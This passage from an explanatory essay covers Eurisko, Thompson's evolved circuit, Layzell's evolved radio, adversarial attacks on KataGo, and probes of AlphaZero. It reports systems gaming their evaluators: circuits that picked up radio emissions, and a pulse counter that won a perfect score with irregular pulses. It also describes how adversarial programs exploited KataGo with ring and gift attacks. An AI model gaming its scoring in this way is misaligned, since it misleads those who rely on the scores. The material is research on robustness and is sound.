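Another of Eurisko's heuristics was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, this heuristic was among the first that Eurisko deleted, so the rest survived. If the program had gone through them in a different order, it might have deleted much of its work before Lenat came in the next morning.

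### Why did these programs work?

Lenat could explain H59 once he had watched it. He took longer to explain why AM had found so much mathematics and why Eurisko had at first found so little, and other researchers were not sure he had succeeded.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's earlier program, AM, to illustrate a wider problem in AI research, which often relied on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear. They argued that AM performed well but that its techniques were obscure, partly because Lenat's published account did not match his code. His thesis listed 243 rules, but the code merged many of them, leaving about 150, some of them very long. Lenat disputed several of the criticisms but accepted this one, and he agreed that the field needed better standards of reporting. He also conceded that the obscure parts mattered, because much of AM's power came from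 how it wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, also appeared in 1984 and made that the centre of its explanation. AM, which had seemed to be exploring mathematics, was altering short pieces of Lisp, a language that suits mathematics extremely well. Lenat's example is the concept "set of sets". AM defined it with a couple of lines of code that checked whether a thing was a set and whether everything in it was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in those lines defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. The program needed no insight to get there, because in Lisp a small change to a useful definition often produced another useful one.

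As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random-looking changes to them stopped producing useful results. Heuristics had this problem from the start, because Lisp doesn't suit rules of thumb as naturally as it suited AM's early definitions. On this account, Eurisko improved when its small slots made the thing being edited about as small as the edit again. Lenat first blamed AM's trouble on a lack of heuristics, but later gave even more weight to the form in which the program stored its knowledge.

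Eurisko's attempts to improve its own code fit this explanation. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a more thorough one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko found that the two were related and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. This sometimes helped, but most of the replacements were bugs, because EQ treats two separate lists as different even when their contents are the same. Lenat found that Eurisko's changes to code succeeded only where he had already divided the code into slots. He compared an ordinary large program to thousands of parts in unstable balance, where almost any random change does damage.

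The explanation is good, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Lenat derived his conditions for success from AM's and Eurisko's record and then used them to explain that record, which he admitted was circular. He did make a more direct comparison in a simulation of evolving animals, where mutations guided by heuristics brought rapid progress and random ones brought almost none. This suggests that the heuristics themselves helped, but Lenat gives no figures, and he did not vary the language he wrote the definitions in. A fairer test of his theory would have given AM the same heuristics but a language poorly suited to mathematics. If the theory was right, AM's discoveries should have stopped.

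Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had followed up AM with studies of this kind. He called the program a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because researchers had not established what caused it. Ken Haase, who rebuilt Eurisko at MIT as a program called Cyrano, was kinder in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987). He pointed out that AI researchers usually abandoned a project after a few impressive examples, while Lenat had at least gone back to explain AM's problems. But he also noted that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM seemed to promise had never appeared.

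### The recovered code

For decades other researchers could not check any of this on Eurisko itself, because Lenat kept its source code private and later said that he had no copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer called White_Flame found the code among Lenat's old Stanford files, which an online archive had kept behind a password while Lenat was alive. White_Flame's account, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, adds that another programmer, seveno4, later got Eurisko running "with almost no changes". Anyone can now run it by following the instructions in seveno4's *EURISKO*.

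So far this confirms that the recovered files form a working program, but not why the program succeeded. The instructions include no analysis of Eurisko's output. According to a post on a Traveller forum, *Eurisko lives*, the people working on the code had promised to release the fleet-design files later. Running old code can reveal things that readers have overlooked. When the project described in *Executable Archaeology* (2026) revived the Logic Theorist, a program from 1956, it pointed out that the published version could find the steps of a proof but could not print the proof.

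Someone with the fleet files could test Lenat's 60/40 estimate by letting Eurisko design ships without a person deleting its bad ideas every morning. The result might still be hard to interpret, because the files at Stanford may not contain the rules that won the tournaments. Lenat ran the fleet searches on Xerox machines, and Eurisko's rules changed as it ran.

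## An evolved circuit that its designer could not fully explain

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used evolutionary search to produce an electronic circuit that, unlike Eurisko, had no rules people could read. The search tested every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation, so any physical property of the chip could affect the score. The final circuit did its job perfectly in the laboratory. But in Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997), an article for New Scientist, Thompson admitted that he didn't have "the faintest idea how it works", though two years later he could explain most of it.

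### A circuit described by 1,800 bits

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. His chip had a 64 by 64 grid of small units called cells, and he used only a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours with a simple logical operation such as AND and send on the result, or pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Each cell had 18 bits of settings, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. That allows 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations, a number with 542 digits. None of them could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

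The circuit had to distinguish two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves, which are signals that jump back and forth between high and low. Ideally, its output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, a regular signal that keeps a chip's parts in step, because a designer could count the ticks between one peak of the tone and the next. But in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no outside components that could serve as a timer. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to tell apart intervals some 100,000 times longer than its own reactions. Many people thought this would be impossible.

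### Scoring and breeding

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. To score one, the equipment loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each kind in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each tone, and the evaluator compared the totals:

score = |k₁L − k₂H| / 10

Here L is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone, H is the sum for the 10 kHz tone, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that differ by less than 1%. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so it didn't matter which tone produced the 5 volts.

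Thompson had to revise this evaluator before the search made progress. An earlier version checked only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and it failed because even very small improvements had to be rewarded for the search to work. Small measurement errors also gave a positive score to useless circuits that only copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson therefore chose k₁ and k₂ so that these circuits would score zero.

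After each round, the best circuit went into the next generation unchanged. The computer bred the other 49 from parents it picked by rank, giving the best circuit twice as many expected offspring as the middle-ranked one. The computer joined part of one parent's string to part of another's with a probability of 0.7, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. The table shows how the best circuit's output changed.

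| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still roughly a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from occasional spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible faults |

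Thompson let the search run to about generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took the best circuit from that generation. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones.

The intermediate outputs showed that the circuit was not working digitally. The chip's makers meant each cell to be either fully on or fully off. But a cell is made of transistors, which pass through all the voltages in between. Digital designers avoid those voltages by giving each part time to settle before its input changes again. Thompson's evaluator did not reward circuits for following this convention. He wrote that some of the waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

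Engineers follow such conventions because they could not design much without them. As Thompson describes it, they divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and then do the same at the next level up. Designing his circuit on paper without these restrictions would have required equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in it. The search needed no equations because it only compared scores, but nothing in it favoured a circuit with separate parts that a person could study one at a time.

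### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson could read all 1,800 bits of the final circuit, and a diagram of its connections showed a tangle of feedback loops. To find which cells the circuit needed, he used *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system, or holding it constant, to see what depends on it. Researchers now use ablation to study neural networks.

He first traced every path that led to the output and discarded the rest of the circuit, which left about half of it. Then a program picked a cell at random, fixed its result at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and picked another.

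The tests in this procedure missed the harm from fixing any one of certain cells in the top left corner because it was so small, but by the time the program had fixed all of them, the circuit was noticeably worse. For these cells, Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

Thompson concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells, but he also found cells that he could not hold at a constant value without harming the circuit, even though they had no wired path to the output. Most of these were in the top left corner, and holding one of them constant caused only slight problems, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to another cell, at the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely. No neighbouring cell used that cell's result, though two working connections did pass through it. Thompson suspected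 that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

Popular accounts made the circuit seem stranger than it was. Davidson reported 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no path to the output, and wrote that the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives the total as 37, presumably the sum of Davidson's figures, and says the circuit could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five. Thompson himself gave only the figure 32 and reported severe damage from just one unconnected cell. Damn Interesting also names "magnetic flux" as the likely cause, which is more specific than the tentative suggestion it is based on, one of two that Thompson made. His later analysis pointed to signal delays instead.

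### A light bulb and an open window

The circuit could keep time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature. During the search, the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly in that range. It also handled tones that had not been used in the search. At 31 °C, the output stayed at 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz, flickered for tones between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz, and stayed at 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz.

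Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C by putting a 60-watt light bulb next to it, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes shifted the boundary between "high" and "low" tones. The hot circuit's output began to drop briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone, and the cold circuit's output began to jump to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 area of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the search recovered perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

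Nobody could have confidently edited this circuit by hand, but the search could adapt it to new conditions fairly quickly. This only partly passes the test of change, because the result was a new circuit, and what people had learned about the old one might not apply to it. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures, so that a circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly on the others.

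### What the circuit does during a pulse

Thompson next worked on the circuit with his colleague Paul Layzell. *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (Thompson and Layzell, 1999) concentrated on whether an engineer could trust such a circuit to keep working. The search had tested each candidate for only five seconds. Some systems with feedback behave normally for a long while and then suddenly change with no outside cause, and a five-second test would almost certainly miss such a change.

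They began by drawing the circuit as a logic diagram, on the temporary assumption that every cell was an ordinary logic gate. The diagram had three parts, which they called A, B and C. They also found that the circuit responds to the length of each high stretch of the input, or *pulse*, and ignores the length of the low stretches. A pulse lasts 50 microseconds for the faster tone and 500 for the slower. Their account of what happens runs as follows:

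1. When a pulse begins, all the gates in A and B settle within 20 nanoseconds and then stay fixed. Part C, a loop that supplies the output, holds its value.
2. When the pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, in one of two ways depending on how long the pulse lasted.
3. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output, within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

If the circuit is completely inactive during the pulse, it is unclear how the second step can depend on the pulse's length. Thompson and Layzell doubted that the circuit was inactive and looked for hidden activity. They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its idle level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Some of these probes upset the circuit or stopped it working, but Thompson and Layzell were able to observe at least one signal from every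 loop in a working circuit, and none of these signals changed during a pulse. To check for signals too brief to see this way, they built a detector out of two spare cells, and it detected nothing.

They also went back through the circuit's *lineage*, its chain of parent versions, to find the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, that circuit's output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its parent's output had always oscillated at the lower frequency. Yet the two circuits had the same logic diagram. The mutations between them had changed things such as the source of an input that a cell did not use, which should have made no difference.

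By the end, Thompson and Layzell understood the third step well and could reproduce it in a simulation. That step also explained the influence of the unconnected cells, which all lay on or next to the paths carrying signals from A to B and C. The delays on those paths were crucial. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

They never found out what changed during the pulse. The change did not occur in the simulation or in a copy of the circuit that they built from separate chips. They ruled out hidden signals, the chip heating itself, and gates hovering between two states. They guessed that a stray capacitance, an unintended place where charge could collect, slowly charged or discharged. In 2002, Bird and Layzell still described this as only a possibility in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Even so, the circuit was far less mysterious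 than Damn Interesting suggested when it said that nobody had "the foggiest notion how it worked".

### Whether partial understanding is enough

Thompson and Layzell argued that an engineer can get useful assurance from an incomplete analysis. Every pulse forces the gates into the same fixed state, so an odd pattern of activity cannot build up over hours of use. They therefore considered sudden long-term misbehaviour "highly unlikely", even though they could not identify the timing mechanism. As a further precaution, engineers can put a complicated circuit inside a simpler system that detects a failure and resets it, which is easier if they know some of the ways the circuit is likely to fail.

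The argument is persuasive for the gates but less so for the unexplained part. Whatever measures the pulse keeps changing while the gates are fixed, so fixing the gates does not reset it. It probably starts afresh, or nearly afresh, with each pulse, because a single long pulse after several short ones was enough to switch the output. But because nobody knows what it is, nobody can say how ten years of wear would affect it.

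The engineers Davidson interviewed reacted to this in very different ways. Inman Harvey, who headed Thompson's research centre, asked who could be sued if an evolved chip failed in a safety-critical system. Pierre Marchal of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology was untroubled, because nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. He pointed out that the bug in Intel's Pentium chip did not come to light until a year after Intel made the first one. But both men thought thorough testing under all likely conditions would be enough.

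Marchal was right about microprocessors, but the conventions of digital design narrow the conditions a tester must consider to a fairly short list. For an evolved circuit, the list could include almost anything in the room. One of Layzell's circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### The evolved radio

Layzell had built his own test platform for evolving hardware, partly because test instruments can reach only a small region of an FPGA. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes the platform, which connected plug-in components through a grid of electronic switches that the search could open and close.

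He used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. He supplied no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so at first the search had nothing to improve on. To get it started, he also rewarded circuits for the strength of their output, even if it was only noise. Ten of his 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target.

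Some of the other high-scoring circuits were picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them, rather than oscillating stably. The evaluator sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board, joined to an open switch, acted as an aerial. Layzell had given the search no radio parts and no information about radio waves.

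This was objective hacking, like Eurisko's 101-person crews. Lenat could in principle have found Eurisko's loophole by reading the rules he had typed in. But the loophole in Layzell's experiment depended on what other people's computers were emitting, so he could not have found it by reading anything he had written.

Some circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts and stopped when Layzell unplugged it. He confirmed this in a simulation, where a circuit worked once he added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope. The circuit that stopped when the soldering iron was turned off was harder to explain. When Layzell reloaded it, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the same order as before. Bird and Layzell think it needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only this order produced.

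Even the successful oscillators were hard to explain. When Layzell replaced the transistors with supposedly identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. He also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance he expected them to have, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because its programmer has to decide in advance which physical effects to include, and nobody would have included the emissions of a neighbouring PC. They accept that constraining the search could make evolved circuits easier to understand, but it would also sacrifice any advantages the unconventional designs have.

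For many years, few people could explore this trade-off with FPGAs. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) that the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's type of chip and FPGA makers stopped publishing what each configuration bit did. The work became possible again after other engineers deciphered the settings of a newer chip. Whitley and colleagues loaded one hand-designed oscillator into four copies of that chip and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, so chips of the same model still differ enough to disrupt a circuit that depends on their exact timing.

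They then evolved a circuit to produce a set number of pulses per second. The evaluator counted the pulses over one second without checking their spacing. The best circuit got a perfect score with irregular pulses, and its frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz when the researchers kept measuring it.

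## Go and chess programs that join a neural network to a search

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Unlike Thompson's tangled feedback loops, it has two separate parts, and its designers knew what each was for. Its moves can still be hard to explain, because they depend on how the two parts affect each other.

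According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero had to be much more selective.

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), works in much the same way, and anyone can download it. Researchers outside DeepMind have therefore looked for weaknesses mainly in KataGo.

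### How the programs choose a move

For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth considering, and estimates who is winning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in AlphaZero this estimate is the expected result of the game, where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

The search, called *Monte Carlo tree search*, builds a tree of possible continuations. It starts at the current position and works its way down, and at each position it follows the move with the highest score:

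Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- **Q** is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move so far, from the point of view of the player making it.
- **P** is the *prior*, the probability that the network gave the move.
- **N** is the number of times the search has visited the position.
- **n** is the number of times it has tried this move there.
- **c** is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

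When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and has the network evaluate it. It then updates the averages along the path and starts again from the current position in the game. After a set number of these rounds, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often.

Q favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which favours moves that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so the search gradually stops trying a move unless the results are good.

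The search also produces training data for the network. As the program plays against itself, it records how often the search tried each move and who won the game. Training then adjusts the network to predict both, and the improved network guides the next round of searches.

### A reply the search may never try

Suppose that the opponent has a strong reply to a move the program is considering, but the network gives this reply a prior of only 0.001. If c is 1.5 and the search has visited the position 1,000 times without trying the reply, the exploration bonus is

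1.5 × 0.001 × √1,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.047

Suppose another reply has a prior of 0.6 and an average value of 0.2, and the search has tried it 800 times. Its bonus is about 0.036, for a total of 0.236. Programs differ in the Q they give to an untried move, but if that Q is 0, the strong reply scores just 0.047 and the search picks the other one. If the other reply kept its average value and its share of the visits, the search would not try the strong reply until nearly 20,000 visits.

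Even then, the bonus would halve after a single try. The search would soon return to the strong reply only if the network gave the resulting position a high value. So the search can overlook a strong reply for a very long time if the network underrates both the move and the resulting position.

Training may not fix this, because the network can't learn from a move that the search never tries. To reduce the problem, KataGo adds random noise to the priors during self-play. It also forces extra visits to moves from the current position, but only to moves the search has already tried.

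Someone who inspected the two parts separately would find one low probability among hundreds in the network and a sensible procedure, carried out correctly, in the search. But whether the program overlooks the reply depends on the prior, the values, the constant c and the number of visits together. For the same reason, the move the network rates highest is not necessarily the one AlphaZero plays, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

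### Weak programs that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually with 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. By 2022 the program KataGo was far stronger than any human player, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs that beat it despite playing Go badly (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

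Each of these programs, called *adversaries*, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. It first played against older, weaker versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game.

The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang's team then added a handwritten rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But a new adversary, trained against the protected version, found a different weakness, much as Eurisko found a new winning fleet after the Traveller organisers changed their rules.

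The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated the program's chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the capture. The table shows how the adversary did against KataGo without the added rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
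|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search clearly helped, but the last two rows show 41 and 36 wins out of 50, and that difference could be due to chance.

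The adversary loses to human amateurs. Its method is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

People can therefore describe this weakness and predict when it will cause KataGo to make mistakes. They learned to do so only after seeing the pattern in the adversary's games, even though Go players had been using KataGo since 2019.

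Wang's team also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its responses to two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The responses were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few groups of units responded very differently. A later version of KataGo, trained to resist the attack, had changed in the same units. This is a good clue to where the network handles rings, but it does not show how the network wrongly decides that a ring is safe.

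### Three defences and what they ruled out

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the latest version at 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

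Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on many more ring positions. They also trained KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat it again. Finally, they used a different type of neural network. The table shows how some of the new adversaries did.

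| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

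The nine rounds helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, and the trained KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds almost every time. But small changes to the size or contents of the ring made the attack work again. These variations are hardly different to a human player, and none is much harder to defend against than the others.

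In the gift attack, which involved no ring, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from taking a stone back. One of the network's inputs marked the moves this rule forbade, so KataGo had the information it needed.

The third defence tested a theory about why the ring attack works. KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose units each combine information from a small neighbourhood of the board. Wu had suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. With enough search, the program played at the level of top humans, but it was still vulnerable to the ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against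 this program, won 2.5% of games when the program had 512 visits per move.

This is strong evidence against Wu's explanation, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so it may not discover how to attack a ring. This explanation fits the way the search and the network train each other, but so far the researchers have reached it only by elimination. The vulnerable programs also all used deep neural networks, which could be the cause instead. A more direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program without self-play and then attack it.

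Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it. They also suggested finding ways to produce training attacks with less computing, since in the nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. They had not shown that any of these would work. KataGo's developers could change its response to a particular attack fairly easily, but they could not remove the general weakness.

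### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero's training included no human games, so its network could have learned to play chess using ideas that no human player would recognise. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, checked whether it had learned familiar ideas such as material (the total value of the pieces), king safety and mobility.

The team used *probes*, simple formulas for predicting a fact about the position from the activity in one layer of a network. For example, a probe might predict whether the player to move still has both bishops. The team fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. They did this for every layer and at many stages of training to see where and when a concept could be predicted from the network's activity.

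Many human concepts did appear in the network. Before about 32,000 training steps, the probes for many of them were inaccurate. After that, the probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and usually levelled off by about the tenth of the 20 layers. The team also tried to predict the network's estimate of who was winning from the difference in pieces alone. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting values for the pieces were close to those that beginners learn from books.

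Before seeing the team's other results, Kramnik compared games the network played at different stages of training. He noticed that it first learned what the pieces were worth and later became better at judging attacks on the king. The probes had shown a similar order.

A probe can find a concept in a network even when the concept has little influence on the result. One probe could find Stockfish's "imbalance" measure, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, in the network's early layers but not in the last shared layer. The measure contributed almost nothing to the network's estimate of who was winning. McGrath and colleagues accept that probes in general reveal correlations rather than causes.

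Some of the probes' largest errors suggest that the search affected what the network learned. In 12 positions, the probe's score was much better for White than Stockfish's, and in all of them White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish looks further ahead during exchanges, but AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through one. McGrath and colleagues think that AlphaZero's network therefore had to learn to do some of the looking ahead itself. If they are right, fully understanding the network's estimates requires knowing how the search works.

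Knowing the training method would not have been enough to predict AlphaZero's style either. In one common opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. The team trained AlphaZero four times, starting from different random weights. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the remaining two strongly preferred the second reply.

The later layers remain largely unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in another chess network. The network's early layers represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contributed more to its playing strength.

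### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that people have already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts, using AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line that it had also examined. They then looked for a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger throughout the better line. In mathematical terms, they looked for a list of numbers v with the smallest possible total size, ignoring signs, such that

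v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the better line, z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Keeping v small makes most of its entries zero, so it describes something fairly specific. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

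This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless. To filter them, the team tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1% of the rest because they fit human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions before solving new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

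| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the average gain statistically significant, but they describe the study as only a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

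The improvement is encouraging, but the concepts may not have caused it. The grandmasters might instead have learned that AlphaZero's solutions tend to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced already look for unusual ideas. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the team divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped show whether the concepts mattered, but the team does not report one. They did make this comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

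One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen and still have the better game, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn move.

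The steps of this plan are easy to follow once pointed out, but what the plan shares with the other puzzles for the same concept is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in terms of tactical threats and better placement of the pieces, but admit that this may not capture the whole idea. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none out of four puzzles to two out of four, so a player may learn to predict some of AlphaZero's moves before anyone can put the underlying idea into words. The team has published all the puzzles, so other researchers could test them on new players and include the control group that this study lacked.

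## Evolved and trained neural networks that draw the same picture

Barrat expected each black-box technique in a system to make the system harder to understand. If he was right, an evolved neural network should be harder to understand than one trained in the ordinary way. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, offers a way to check, because an evolved neural network drew every picture on it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, trained ordinary networks to draw three of these pictures, looked inside both kinds, and found the evolved networks much easier to understand.

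### Breeding a skull

A Picbreeder network draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it receives the horizontal position x, the vertical position y, the distance from the centre and a constant, and returns three numbers that specify a colour.

Its units do not all use the same function. A unit with a sine function produces repeating stripes, for example, and one with a bell-shaped curve produces symmetry:

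g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

Squaring x removes its sign, so the points 0.5 and −0.5 both give about 0.56. Any later unit that depends on x only through this one treats the left and right halves of the picture alike.

A visitor to the site saw 15 pictures and picked one or more. The software then mutated the networks that generated those pictures, recombining them if the visitor had picked several, to make the next 15. The networks started small, and mutations altered their weights and occasionally added a unit or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue from it, so many people might contribute to one picture's lineage. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) reports over 10,000 published images. There was no overall goal, so someone whose picture of an egg began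 to look like a teapot could start selecting the pictures that looked most like teapots.

### Training a copy

Kumar and colleagues wanted to train a network to draw the same skull as an evolved network, but the evolved network's wiring was irregular, with connections that skipped several layers, and training on that wiring got stuck in all three attempts. They therefore converted the network into an equivalent one with regular layers, adding units that only pass a value along. They then gave it random weights and trained it by *gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting all the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The error was the average squared difference from the evolved skull's colours over 256 by 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical. The team did the same with a butterfly and an apple.

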